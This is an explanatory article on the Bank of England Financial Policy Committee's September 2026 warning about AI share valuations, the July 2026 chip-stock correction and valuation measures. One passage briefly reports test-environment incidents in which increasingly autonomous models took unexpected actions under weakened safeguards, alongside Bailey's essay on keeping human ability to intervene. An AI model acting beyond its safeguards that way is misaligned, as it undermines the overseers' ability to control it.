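# The Bank of England's September 2026 warning on AI valuations

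## What is the Financial Policy Committee, and what does it watch?

The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) of the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole and acts to reduce them. After its meeting on 25 September 2026, the committee warned about AI valuations, meaning the market prices, relative to earnings, of companies whose expected profits depend heavily on artificial intelligence. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for that month said that these valuations remained vulnerable to a sharper fall than July's and that several linked financial risks had become more likely to occur together. Most of these companies are American, and the FPC has no authority over them.

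The committee grew out of the financial crisis of 2008, when the government had to bail out some banks. Supervisors had concentrated on individual banks, leaving a gap in oversight of the system that connected them. An interim committee started work in 2011, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* page. Parliament then made it permanent through section 4 of the *Financial Services Act 2012*, which added a part on financial stability to the *Bank of England Act 1998* and took effect on 1 April 2013.

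### Members and objectives

The FPC has thirteen members, twelve of whom can vote. Six are senior Bank staff: the Governor, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the committee, four deputy governors, and the executive director for financial stability strategy and risk. The chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms and markets behave, also has a vote. The Treasury appoints five members from outside the Bank, according to *Financial Policy Committee*, a page on the Chicago Booth business school's faculty site. The July 2026 edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* lists them as Stephen Blyth, Jon Hall, Randall Kroszner, Liz Oakes and Carolyn Wilkins. The thirteenth member, a Treasury official, attends without a vote.

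By law, the chair must seek consensus wherever possible. *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024), an account of the committee's first decade, reports that it had never needed to vote. The committee therefore publishes one agreed text, with no vote count to show how divided its members were.

The committee's main objective is to help the Bank protect and enhance the stability of the UK financial system. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Strategy* (2023) links stability to the vital services of making payments, channelling savings into investment, and insuring against risk. A stable system can keep providing these while it absorbs a shock, and share prices may fall a long way without endangering them. Subject to this objective, the FPC must also support the government's economic policy, including growth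 and employment.

The law also limits what the FPC can do. Section 9C of the 1998 Act does not authorise it to do anything that, in its own opinion, would probably do significant harm to the financial sector's ability to contribute to growth in the medium or long term. John Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the UK's finance minister), restated that limit on 28 October 2026 in HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), its latest annual letter to the committee. The FPC must reply, and must give reasons if it proposes not to follow a recommendation. So even when the FPC is worried about an AI boom, it has a duty not to prevent useful investment. In the same letter, Healey wrote of both the opportunities and the risks of AI.

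The FPC is separate from the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), the Bank committee that sets interest rates, though people often confuse the two. The Bank of England's *The BoE statutory monetary policy objectives* quotes the MPC's first objective from section 11 of the 1998 Act, which is "to maintain price stability", that is, to keep inflation under control. The two committees share several members and can observe each other's briefings, but they would look at the same event differently. If American shares fell by a third, the MPC would consider the effect on spending and inflation in Britain, while the FPC would consider whether banks could bear their losses and keep lending, and whether the bond markets still worked.

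### Powers

The FPC's strongest power is to issue binding instructions, called directions, to the FCA or to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank that supervises individual banks and insurers. Directions can cover only tools that Parliament has approved. Some of these tools concern capital, a bank's own resources that absorb unexpected losses. The FPC can change how much capital banks hold against lending to particular sectors, set a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, or limit the size of mortgages relative to house prices and borrowers' incomes. Of these three powers, the FPC had used only the minimum capital ratio by September 2024.

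The FPC can make recommendations to more bodies than it can direct, but its recommendations are less binding than its directions. The PRA and FCA must either comply with a recommendation or explain publicly why they have not, while other bodies have no legal duty to respond. Bennett and colleagues count 24 recommendations between 2013 and 2024. In June 2014, the FPC recommended limiting mortgages of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of a lender's new home loans. In September 2022, it recommended that the Bank act to calm the market for gilts (UK government bonds), and the Bank made temporary purchases of them.

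Every quarter the committee also sets the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB), extra capital that banks must hold in normal times and may use in a downturn. At the June 2026 rate of 2%, a bank with £100 billion of UK lending, adjusted for how risky each loan is, must hold £2 billion of capital on top of its other requirements. If heavy losses threaten, the FPC can cut the rate to zero, as it did when the Covid-19 pandemic reached Britain. The bank may then use the £2 billion to absorb losses, when it might otherwise have turned borrowers away to protect its capital.

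None of this can bring down the share price of Nvidia, the American chip designer, or limit what a data-centre builder in Texas borrows. The FPC can make British banks sturdier, and it can press for common standards through international bodies such as the Financial Stability Board, which Bailey chairs. Beyond that, it can issue public warnings, which Bennett and colleagues treat as a form of action because banks and investors may reduce their risks after reading them. Before the UK left the European Union, for instance, the FPC kept a public checklist of the arrangements that governments and firms still had to make. Bennett and colleagues also admit that warnings were not always enough before 2008.

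### The record and the Financial Stability Report

The FPC publishes a record after each of its quarterly meetings. It contains the committee's headline judgements, followed by numbered paragraphs on what the members discussed and decided. The Financial Stability Report (FSR) is longer and comes out twice a year, as the law requires. The Bank presents it to Parliament. It contains the charts, data and scenarios behind the committee's judgements, and the July 2026 edition ran to 130 pages. The Chancellor and the Governor met on 26 February 2026 to discuss the previous edition, according to the government's *Meeting minutes* (2026).

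The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November was the second FSR of the year, after one in July. The September meeting fell between them. The committee had announced its dates in the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), so the warning was not an emergency statement. September is one of the two lighter rounds in the committee's year, when staff concentrate on what has changed since the last FSR. Readers who want the evidence behind the September wording need the July or November report.

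### Shocks, vulnerabilities and forecasts

The FPC distinguishes between shocks and vulnerabilities. A shock is an event that hits the financial system, such as a war, a pandemic or a sudden loss of faith in a technology. A vulnerability is a weakness already in the system, such as heavy borrowing, that would make a shock do more damage. In its 2023 strategy, the Bank of England adds that a vulnerability reflects a build-up of imbalances and may make a shock more likely.

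In the gilt crisis of September 2022, the shock was a steep fall in gilt prices. The vulnerability was that liability-driven investment funds, which pension schemes use to match their assets to the pensions they will owe, had borrowed against gilts. As prices fell, this debt forced them to sell gilts to meet their lenders' demands, which pushed prices down further.

The committee spends most of its effort on vulnerabilities because it can do something about them. It tries to build a financial system that could cope with any shock, including ones it did not foresee. AI could be a source of both vulnerabilities and shocks. In the July Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England wrote that AI could create new vulnerabilities, for example by concentrating stock markets in a few companies. It could also trigger losses from older weaknesses, or send shocks to Britain from abroad.

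This reasoning also explains why the FPC's documents use "could" and "might" so often. The committee describes what would follow if something went wrong, without predicting that it will. For the July FSR, Bank staff examined how a 45% fall in the American stock market over six quarters would affect the UK economy. They chose that fall as a severe case, not as a forecast for share prices.

Conditional warnings are hard to test, because a calm year does not refute one and a crash with an unrelated cause would not confirm it. Changes in the wording are easier to test. In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025), the FPC judged that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased, and in July 2026 it judged that the risk "remains high". The committee gave no percentage either time, but it did commit to a view of how the risk was changing.

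### The vocabulary of the warning

A share's *valuation* is its price relative to the company's earnings. If a company has a market value of £30 billion and makes £1 billion a year, investors are paying £30 for each £1 of annual profit, a price-to-earnings ratio of 30. That is expensive if profits stay the same, but if they triple, those investors will have paid only ten times the new earnings. A high ratio alone therefore does not prove that a share is overpriced.

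A *correction* is a marked fall from a recent peak, by convention 10% or more, although the FPC sets no fixed threshold. A share index that drops from 5,000 to 4,400 has fallen 12%. It then needs to rise almost 14% to return to 5,000.

The figure to follow for government debt is the *yield*, the annual return a buyer earns at the current market price. A bond that will pay £104 in a year yields 4% if it costs £100. If the price falls to £99, the buyer still receives £104, so the yield rises to just over 5%. The same change in yield moves the price of a longer bond much further. A ten-year bond that pays £4 a year loses nearly £8 of its £100 price when yields rise from 4% to 5%.

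*Leverage* is the use of borrowed money to hold more assets than one's own capital would buy. A fund with £10 million of its own that borrows £40 million can hold £50 million of shares, five times its capital. If those shares fall by 10%, the fund loses £5 million, half its capital, and its remaining £45 million of shares are nine times the capital it has left. To get back to five times, it must sell £20 million of shares into an already falling market. In the July FSR, the Bank of England cited such forced selling as a reason leverage makes sudden market falls more likely and more violent.

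The FPC says a risk *crystallises* when it turns into actual losses or disruption. A bank that has lent £100 million to a data-centre company runs a risk while the loan is outstanding. If the company fails and the bank recovers £60 million, the risk has crystallised as a loss of £40 million. In 2026 the committee was particularly worried that several risks might crystallise at the same time.

### Why a British committee watches American companies

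In the 1998 Act, Parliament defined a systemic risk as one that threatens the UK financial system or a significant part of it, wherever the risk arises. American AI companies pose such a risk mainly because of their size. According to the July FSR, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, made up about half the value of the world's listed shares. AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500, up from a quarter in 2022. The AI companies in the index therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of the world's stock market value.

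British share indices contain far fewer AI companies than American ones, and the Bank judged in July that a fall in share prices alone would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly. It was concerned about the knock-on effects. Investors who lose money on American shares tend to pull back from other risky assets too, which makes it harder and more expensive for British companies to borrow.

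London's position as a financial centre adds to this. Banks there accept shares as security for loans to hedge funds, which are private investment funds that often use a lot of leverage. The Bank's data showed that this lending was rising. Some of these funds also hold UK government bonds, known as gilts, so losses on shares in New York could lead them to sell gilts in London.

British households are also exposed to AI valuations through their pensions. On the July figures, a saver with £40,000 in a fund that tracks the world's stock markets would have around £10,000 in American AI companies, perhaps without knowing it. The Business Index's *Bank of England Boss Warns AI Markets Have Priced Every Company* (2026), a newsletter article, listed pensions among the things an AI correction could hit. There is little evidence on pensions' total exposure, and the amount will vary widely between schemes,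 since traditional schemes that promise a fixed pension often rely heavily on gilts.

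## What did the committee say on 30 September 2026?

The Financial Policy Committee met on 25 September 2026, and the Bank of England published the record on 30 September. The committee warned that AI valuations remained vulnerable to a sharper correction than July's, and it thought that risks to financial stability in general had grown since the summer. Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, a Business Matters article, quoted the record: "The likelihood that interconnected vulnerabilities in the financial system crystallise has risen." Ingham reported that the reasons included AI and renewed conflict in the Middle East.

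### The warning on AI valuations

The committee compared the risk with July's fall and concluded that a worse one was possible. "Sharper" could mean deeper, faster or both. The severe case in the July Financial Stability Report is a 45% fall in American shares over six quarters, which is deep but fairly slow, averaging about 9.5% a quarter. A 20% fall in one week would destroy less wealth but could be more dangerous for hedge funds that had bought shares with borrowed money, because their lenders can demand extra security within a day.

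As well as shareholders' losses, the committee was concerned about how an AI crash could affect global growth and government bond yields. Yields could move either way. Frightened investors often move from shares into government bonds, which pushes yields down, but a weak economy brings in less tax and makes governments borrow more, which can push yields up.

When the committee met, yields in a number of advanced economies had already reached levels not seen since 2008, according to Financial News' summary of the record, *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026).

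### Interconnected vulnerabilities

When vulnerabilities are interconnected, losses in one market can cause losses in another. High bond yields and high AI valuations are an example. Much of an AI company's share price reflects profits it may earn years from now, and those profits are worth less today when safe government bonds pay more. At a yield of 4%, £100 due in ten years is worth about £68 now, and at 5% it is worth about £61. A sell-off in government bonds could therefore lower AI share prices by raising yields, even if investors' expectations for AI had not changed.

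Like the earlier warnings, the sentence Ingham quoted contains no percentage, so it could describe a rise in the likelihood from 2% to 3% or from 20% to 40%. Financial News reported that the committee was measuring the change from its previous meeting, on 26 June, so the comparison covers only three months.

### "Mostly gradual"

The committee also offered some reassurance, saying that the financial system had so far been resilient to higher yields and that "market adjustments have been mostly gradual" (quoted in Financial News). The quoted remark probably refers mainly to bond markets, because it came alongside the point about yields, so it is weak evidence that the committee saw July's fall in AI shares as gentle.

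The committee was more worried about gilts. Hedge funds' leverage in that market was stable but elevated, and a sharp adjustment remained possible. Suppose a fund buys £100 million of gilts with £4 million of its own money and £96 million borrowed through repo (short-term loans secured on bonds). If gilt prices fall by 3%, the fund loses £3 million and has £1 million of capital left. To return to its original leverage, it must sell £72 million of gilts. If the fall took six months, the fund could sell gradually or find new investors, but if it happened in a day, the fund might have to sell at once, alongside other funds in the same position.

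A gradual rise in yields is therefore a poor test of how the gilt market would cope with a sudden one. The committee said the danger showed the importance of the Bank's work to make gilt repo more resilient.

### A reform that could add to the risk

The committee kept the countercyclical capital buffer at 2%, but it was also considering looser limits on banks' leverage. In June it had said it intended to consult on reforms to the leverage ratio, the minimum ratio of a bank's capital to its total assets, to make the rules more proportionate and better targeted. The Bank expected to begin the consultation in early 2027, so the leverage rules had not changed by September.

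Financial News reported that the proposals could increase leverage capacity by around 5% at UK banks with significant business in financial markets. A bank whose capital now supports £400 billion of assets could then hold about £420 billion. The committee judged that leverage would rise meaningfully if banks used all of this extra capacity.

Banks could use some of the room for equity prime brokerage, the business of lending to hedge funds and handling their trades in shares. The committee judged that the reforms could therefore raise hedge funds' leverage, which would increase the risk of sharp falls in share prices and of losses for the banks that lend to the funds. This means the committee was considering a change that could worsen the kind of correction it was warning about. It was considering looser rules because capital requirements affect what borrowers pay, and it weighs this cost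 against the benefit of fewer and milder crises.

### Earlier warnings on AI shares

By September 2026 the committee had been warning about AI shares for almost a year. In the record of the committee's October 2025 meeting, the Bank of England wrote that share valuations "appear stretched" on a number of measures, particularly for technology companies focused on AI. Investors were accepting a smaller reward for taking risks. Share prices had risen despite an uncertain economic outlook, and credit spreads, the extra yield companies pay to borrow compared with governments, had narrowed.

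In its October warning, the committee thought stock markets were particularly exposed "should expectations around the impact of AI become less optimistic", according to Computing's *AI bubble heading for ‘market correction’ warns Bank of England*. The growing share of a few companies in stock market indices added to the exposure. Computing's headline was stronger than the article's text, because the committee had written that the risk of a sharp correction had increased, not that a correction was coming.

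Disappointment with AI was only one possible trigger, so AI shares could fall sharply even if the technology was doing well. Axios' *This central bank says what the Federal Reserve won't* (2025) quoted the committee as saying that a "sudden correction" could follow if any of several global risks materialised, including geopolitical tensions, the fragmentation of world trade and pressure on government debt markets. Bloomberg Government's *BOE Says Soaring AI Valuations Risk Sharp Market Correction* (2025) also listed challenges to the independence of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank.

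Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, shared the committee's concern. Axios reported that she had just compared share valuations with those of the internet boom 25 years earlier. The Federal Reserve was not giving the same warning.

Two months later the committee was firmer. In the record published on 2 December 2025, the Bank of England wrote that many risky asset valuations "remain materially stretched", particularly for technology companies. In October the committee had said only that valuations appeared stretched on certain measures, but now it presented this as its own judgement. It also concluded that risks to financial stability had increased during 2025.

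By the spring of 2026, war in the Middle East had become the committee's main subject. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) describes a large shock to global supply, followed by volatile increases in energy prices and government bond yields. The committee expected slower growth, higher inflation and tighter financial conditions. It thought these would interact with weaknesses it had already identified in government debt, risky assets and private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks), making it more likely that "multiple vulnerabilities could crystallise" together.

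The committee's view of AI shares changed less that spring. FIN's *BoE publishes FPC record* (2026), a summary from 1 April, reported that valuations were particularly stretched for American technology companies focused on AI, which is close to the October wording. At its March meeting, the committee added a reason why AI shares might fall at the same time as other assets.

In July the committee became more worried about AI shares themselves. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026) quoted the July Financial Stability Report's description of valuations in the sector as "more stretched". Vulnerabilities in risky assets and private credit had become "more pronounced" during the year, and several problems had become more likely to occur at once. UK lenders and consumers were still "resilient".

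The July report also treated AI as a source of several dangers. *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability* (The News International, 2026) listed exuberant markets, corporate debt and cyber threats. At its June meeting, the committee had noted a substantial increase in leverage in stock markets, Financial News reported. The committee had worried about high prices since October, and by the summer more investors were borrowing to pay them.

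### What was new in September

At its September meeting, the first since AI shares fell in July, the committee judged that AI valuations were still vulnerable to a sharper correction. It reached this view even though lower prices would normally leave less room for a further fall, provided that expected profits had not fallen too.

In September the committee said that the likelihood of several risks crystallising together had risen again since June. It had already described this danger in both spring and summer. It also wrote of "interconnected" vulnerabilities, where in March it had written of "multiple" ones. The new word puts more weight on the links between markets, but the change was small, because the March record had already described how the shock from the war would interact with existing weaknesses.

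The Bank estimated that global AI-related debt issuance had reached about $450 billion by early September, more than double the total for 2025, according to *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026), an article on the technology news site The Next Web.

The committee also discussed AI technology itself. According to Financial News, it pointed to incidents in test environments between July and September, in which increasingly autonomous models took unexpected actions under weakened safeguards. These incidents reinforced the view the committee had formed in July of frontier AI, the most advanced models. Such models could threaten the financial system even if AI shares were cheap, for instance by helping criminals attack a bank's computers.

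### Bailey's essay and his BBC interview

On 30 September the Bank also published an essay by Bailey, the Governor, about controlling frontier AI models, not about share valuations. Bailey argued that society must keep the ability to intervene as models begin to improve themselves, and Ingham reported that Bailey wanted rigorous testing before and after a model's release. According to Harding (2026), in *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*, Bailey proposed understanding and controlling powerful systems first and turning to regulation afterwards.

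Bailey talked about share prices the next day in a BBC interview. "You could see some correction of asset prices at some point," he said, as Dina reported. This was milder than the committee's warning of a sharper correction than July's, and he was speaking for himself rather than presenting a text the members had agreed. His reason for expecting disappointment was that every AI company was "currently priced to be a winner". If five rivals are all priced to win the same market and only one can, investors in the other four will lose money however good the technology turns out to be.

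As an example, Bailey said that Netscape had led internet search before Google. Netscape was actually known for its web browser, but it did lose an early lead in a technology that later succeeded.

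## What happened to AI shares in July 2026?

The July 2026 correction mostly affected the shares of chipmakers, which supply the processors and memory for AI data centres. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 of the world's biggest chipmakers, dropped about 29% between 22 June and 29 July. The S&P 500 closed less than 4% below its record on 29 July and set a new record on 4 August.

The Bank published its July Financial Stability Report on 7 July, in the middle of the fall, but used data only up to 25 June. The report therefore describes only conditions before the fall, such as the build-up of leverage in stock markets.

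### From the June records to the low of 29 July

The PHLX index doubled in the first half of 2026, according to van Doorn (2026), in *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July*. The first large drop came in Seoul on 23 June, when the KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, fell 10%. Two makers of memory chips, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, account for more than half of the index. Reuters' *KOSPI Plunges Nearly 10% After Regulator Warns on Leveraged ETFs* (2026) attributed the fall to foreign investors selling chipmakers' shares after regulators signalled that the rally had overheated.

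American chip shares held up for another week. The PHLX index ended June about 3% below its record, judging by the monthly figures in *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (Vlastelica, 2026). It then lost 12% in the first two trading days of July. Over the same two days the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, hit a record, according to *The AI chip trade cracked this week* (The Next Web, 2026). By 17 July the chip index was down 18.2% for the month.

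The worst days in Seoul were 28 and 29 July, when the KOSPI fell by nearly 11% and then 6%, about 16% in all. On 29 July in New York, the S&P 500 closed at 7,316 and the Nasdaq Composite at 24,443, according to CommBank's *Wall Street drops sharply after Fed holds rates* (2026).

| Index | Last record before the fall | Distance below it on 29 July |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 2 June | 3.9% |
| Nasdaq Composite | June | about 9% |
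| Nasdaq 100 (the exchange's largest non-financial companies) | 2 June | 11% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | 22 June | about 29% |
| KOSPI | about 22 June | almost 40% |

The chip figure is calculated from Vlastelica's numbers, which put the index 23% below its record at the end of July, after an 8.3% rise in the month's last two days. The S&P 500 figure compares the 29 July close with the 7,609.78 in WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 6/2/2026* (2026). CommBank's *Wall Street closes at record highs on AI earnings* dates the previous record to 2 July, but Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* reported that the index did not close above 7,600 between 2 June and 3 August, so the June date must be right. The 29 July close was the lowest in only a month, so the S&P 500 had probably been as low in late June, before most of the fall in chip shares.

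The starting date matters even more for chip shares. On 28 July the PHLX index was 24.5% below its 22 June record, according to Dow Jones' *Nasdaq-100 Is on the Edge of Correction Territory*, but only 4.5% below its 2 June level, according to Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026). The index must have risen by about 26% between those two June dates, so most of the fall by 28 July reversed three weeks of gains.

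### Which companies fell

Memory chipmakers, which had risen the most, were among the biggest losers. Sandisk lost almost half its value in July after rising 858% in the first half of the year. Micron fell 29%. Intel, which mainly makes processors, fell 35%, its worst month since September 2000. The American-listed shares of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, fell only 15%, but the company is so big that this erased more than $380 billion, slightly more than Micron lost. Vlastelica put the loss for the whole PHLX index at $2.2 trillion.

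Shares in Nvidia and Broadcom, two of the main designers of AI chips, rose over July but ended the month below their 22 June prices.

SK Hynix shares fell 35% in Seoul over the month and Samsung shares fell 21%, according to Lee and Cha (2026), in *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee*. Other Asian chip shares also fell. On 29 July alone, the Japanese memory company Kioxia lost 13.9%, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC lost 9.7%, and TSMC's Taipei shares lost 3.5%.

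### The recovery

Shares began to recover on 30 July. Microsoft rose more than 15%, its largest daily gain in 18 years, after a forecast that eased fears about AI spending, according to CommBank's *Wall St ends sharply higher, lifted by Microsoft gains* (2026). The KOSPI rebounded 18% at the end of the month but still ended July down 22%. On 4 August the S&P 500 closed at a record 7,737, up 5.7% in four trading days.

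The S&P 500 reached another record, 7,799, on 13 August, according to The Star's *S&P 500 hits record as rate fears ease* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite closed that day almost 10% above its July low, and the investment platform Vested Finance (2026) later reported a Nasdaq record in its review of the month. The PHLX index of chip shares rose 6.6% on 4 August, but it needed a gain of about 41% from its low to return to its June record.

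The broad American market had thus made up its losses more than seven weeks before the FPC met on 25 September. For the S&P 500, at least, July's fall had not left prices lower, which would have made them less exposed to another fall.

### What set off the fall

Reporters at the time named several triggers. The events are well documented, but the claim that any one of them moved prices is usually a commentator's inference, and the dates rule out some of the events as the original cause.

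On 7 July, Samsung published very strong results that still disappointed investors, and news broke that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was developing its own chip. The PHLX index fell 4.65% that day, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks as AI worries hit chipmakers* (2026). By 20 July, commentators were also blaming cheap Chinese AI models, which might reduce demand for expensive hardware. Axios named Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, as a possible threat to American companies.

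Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported its results in the week of 20 July. It had spent $44.9 billion on investment in the quarter, mostly on AI infrastructure, which was $5.8 billion more than the $39.1 billion in cash its operations generated. It also raised its planned investment for 2026 to as much as $205 billion, compared with the $91 billion it spent in 2025. Roytburg (2026) reported in *A lot of panic around the AI investment* that Alphabet's shares had their worst day of the year, even though the company had just announced the largest quarterly profit in corporate history.

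On 27 July, the Chinese memory maker CXMT listed in Shanghai and its shares rose 466%. Some investors took this as a sign that memory chips would soon be less scarce. Matt Bryson, an analyst at Wedbush, disagreed. CXMT's chips were going mostly into Chinese computers and phones, and the company lacked the most advanced manufacturing equipment. Contract prices for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, were meanwhile settling 20% to 30% higher for the third quarter.

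The chip index had already fallen 18.2% in July before Alphabet reported its results or CXMT listed, so neither event can have started the correction, though they may explain the last part of it.

Worry about AI spending has the best support of the proposed causes, since Alphabet's and Microsoft's shares both moved sharply on news about it. Ohsung Kwon, a strategist at Wells Fargo, objected that if investors doubted the spending would pay off, chipmakers and hyperscalers (the giant technology companies that build data centres) should have fallen together. In July their shares tended to move in opposite directions. This does not rule out the explanation, because a cut in spending would hurt chipmakers' sales but save the hyperscalers cash, so investors who expected a cut might well sell chipmakers and buy hyperscalers.

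Factors other than AI also pulled the market down on 29 July. Oil rose 6.5% that day on news from the war in the Middle East, according to *Stock Market Update*. The Federal Reserve kept interest rates unchanged, but three of its twelve voting members wanted to raise them. Shares in industrial companies fell 3.2%, more than the 2.5% drop in information technology, which would be odd if AI alone had caused the day's losses.

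### Forced selling

At least one large fund, Situational Awareness, had to sell. The hedge fund, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had made concentrated bets on memory and data-centre companies. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. At the lower ratio, a 25% fall in its holdings would have wiped out its capital.

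The fund had also bet against software companies, and their shares rose as investors moved out of chips, so it lost money on both bets, according to The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called*. When its lenders demanded more security, it sold all its listed shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. It kept a stake of roughly $5 billion in the AI company Anthropic, which had no listed shares. The Journal also reported that rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and bet on those shares falling because they expected it would have to sell.

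It is less clear how much this contributed to the correction. Tae Kim, a newsletter writer, thought that forced selling partly explained why many companies' shares had dropped after good results. On 30 July, after news of the sale, many of the same shares jumped by 15% to 25%. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, similarly argued that removing a forced seller had set off the relief rally. However, Microsoft's forecast had come out the evening before, which is another plausible explanation for the rally. The fund's lenders made their demands because its shares had already fallen, so its sales are more likely to have deepened the correction than started it.

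In South Korea, many of the leveraged investors were members of the public. They put about 78 trillion won ($54 billion) into KOSPI shares in May and June, some of it borrowed. Since late May they had also been able to buy exchange-traded funds (ETFs, funds traded on a stock exchange) that magnified the daily moves in a single company's share price. Such a fund has to sell after each fall to keep its leverage constant. Hunter, Wee and Lee described brokers forcibly closing customers' losing positions when there were few buyers, in *South Korea $2 trillion stock rout breaks records*. The exchange halted trading four times in July, and the finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, apologised for allowing the new funds.

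Governor Bailey had raised this kind of borrowing with MPs on 14 July, before the worst of the fall. He said leverage had grown in recent months among hedge funds in stock markets and in ETFs (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

### Bonds and credit

There is much less evidence of trouble outside shares. In its November Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England concluded that weaknesses in the financial system had amplified some market moves since July, but that "spillovers across markets have been limited". This judgement covers more than four months, so it is only indirect evidence about July, and it does not rule out a modest rise in companies' borrowing costs.

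Government bonds did come under pressure that summer, though apparently for other reasons. Investors worried that higher oil prices would keep inflation high and push up interest rates. The sharpest move that Vested Finance described came on 18 and 19 August, when yields on long-term US government bonds jumped to levels last seen in 2007. By then the S&P 500 had recovered, and the jump coincided with the end of a ceasefire with Iran.

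### Deeper, faster or broader

A later correction could be sharper than July's in depth, speed or breadth, and it need not be sharper in all three.

Chip shares fell about 29% from their record high, the Nasdaq 100 fell 11% and the S&P 500 fell 3.9%. A correction is usually defined as a fall of at least 10%, so the S&P 500 did not have one. In the Bank's severe scenario, American shares fall 45%, more than eleven times the S&P 500's fall.

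Both indices fell faster than in the Bank's six-quarter scenario. The PHLX index took 26 trading days to fall from its record to its low, an average loss of about 1.3% a day. Its 12% drop on 1 and 2 July is a useful benchmark for short, sharp falls. The Nasdaq 100 took 39 trading days and lost about 0.3% a day, roughly twice the scenario's pace.

The fall was broad within the chip industry but narrow across the wider market. At the end of July, all 30 companies in the PHLX index were below their 22 June prices, and more than half had lost at least 25%. AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500, so if all of them had fallen by 29% while other shares stayed flat, the index would have lost about 14.5%, nearly four times its actual loss.

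## Were AI shares overpriced?

On several measures, American shares in the summer of 2026 were nearly as expensive as during the dot-com boom, the surge in internet shares that ended in March 2000. But the largest AI companies made big profits, which most internet start-ups of that time never did. Their share prices made sense only if those profits kept growing fast for many years. The evidence could show how much investors were relying on that growth, but not whether they were wrong to expect it.

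### How to measure a valuation

A trailing price-to-earnings ratio divides a company's share price by its reported earnings per share for the past year. A forward ratio instead uses the earnings analysts expect, usually over the next year. Forward ratios suit fast-growing companies better, but in a boom analysts may be as over-optimistic as investors.

Economist Robert Shiller's cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE) compares prices with average earnings over the previous ten years, after inflation. Averaging stops one unusually good or bad year from distorting the result, but it also makes any company that has grown quickly look expensive. Suppose a share costs £25 and the company earned £1 per share last year, after its earnings had grown by 15% a year. The trailing ratio is 25, and if the growth continues the forward ratio is about 22. The CAPE is 43, because earnings averaged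 only 58p per share over the ten years. If earnings had grown by 5% a year, the CAPE would be 31.

Investors also compare shares with government bonds. The equity risk premium is the extra return they expect from shares for taking more risk. Nobody can observe it directly, so analysts often use a rough substitute, the excess CAPE yield. They divide 1 by the CAPE to get an earnings yield, then subtract the after-inflation yield on government bonds. A CAPE of 40 gives an earnings yield of 2.5%. If bonds yield 2% after inflation, the excess is only half a percentage point, so shares offer little extra return for their risk.

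Index concentration is the share of an index's value that comes from a few companies or one industry. High concentration doesn't show whether those companies are overpriced, but if they are, it costs ordinary index investors more.

### 2026 and the dot-com boom

In August 2026, the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE) of the S&P 500 was close to its historical peak, according to *The AI boom*, a blog post by European Central Bank economists (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026). That peak was about 44, in December 1999. The Bank of England's July Financial Stability Report relied mainly on excess yields. The report's figures predate July's fall, but the S&P 500 soon recovered.

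The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025) gives an earlier figure for stock market concentration from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

| Measure for the S&P 500 | Date | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE | August 2026 | Close to its peak of about 44 in December 1999 |
| Excess CAPE yield | June 2026 | Falling towards levels not seen since the dot-com boom |
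| Excess CAPE yield without the 30 leading AI shares | June 2026 | Around its lowest since 2007 |
| Excess yield on earnings expected three years ahead | June 2026 | Around historically low levels |
| Weight of AI companies | June 2026 | About half, up from a quarter in 2022 |
| Weight of the information technology sector | October 2025 | 35%, with concentration above dot-com levels |

Shares looked expensive even without the leading AI companies, so enthusiasm for AI cannot fully explain the high prices. Investors were accepting a low reward for risk across much of the American market.

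The comparison with 2000 also depends on bond yields. In early 2000, inflation-protected American government bonds yielded about 4%, while a CAPE of 44 gives an earnings yield of 2.3%. The excess yield, which is the earnings yield minus the bond yield, was therefore well below zero. The Bank wrote in July 2026 that the measure was moving towards dot-com levels, which suggests that shares were not yet as expensive relative to bonds as they had been at the 2000 peak.

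Two institutions seemed to disagree in October 2025, perhaps because they used different measures. The Financial Policy Committee called valuations "comparable to the peak" of the dot-com bubble, according to City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on ‘high risk’ AI bubble*. A few days later the IMF said that shares looked less overvalued than they had at that peak, although it too warned of a sudden, sharp correction (Stewart and Makortoff, 2025, *US stock markets are at risk of sharp falls, warns IMF*).

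People who doubt that there is a bubble often cite forward ratios, which usually make shares look less expensive than the CAPE does when profits are growing. The Bank's three-year measure weakens that argument, because it shows that even if companies earned everything analysts expected by 2029, shares would still have offered unusually little extra return over bonds.

### Why small changes in expectations move prices so much

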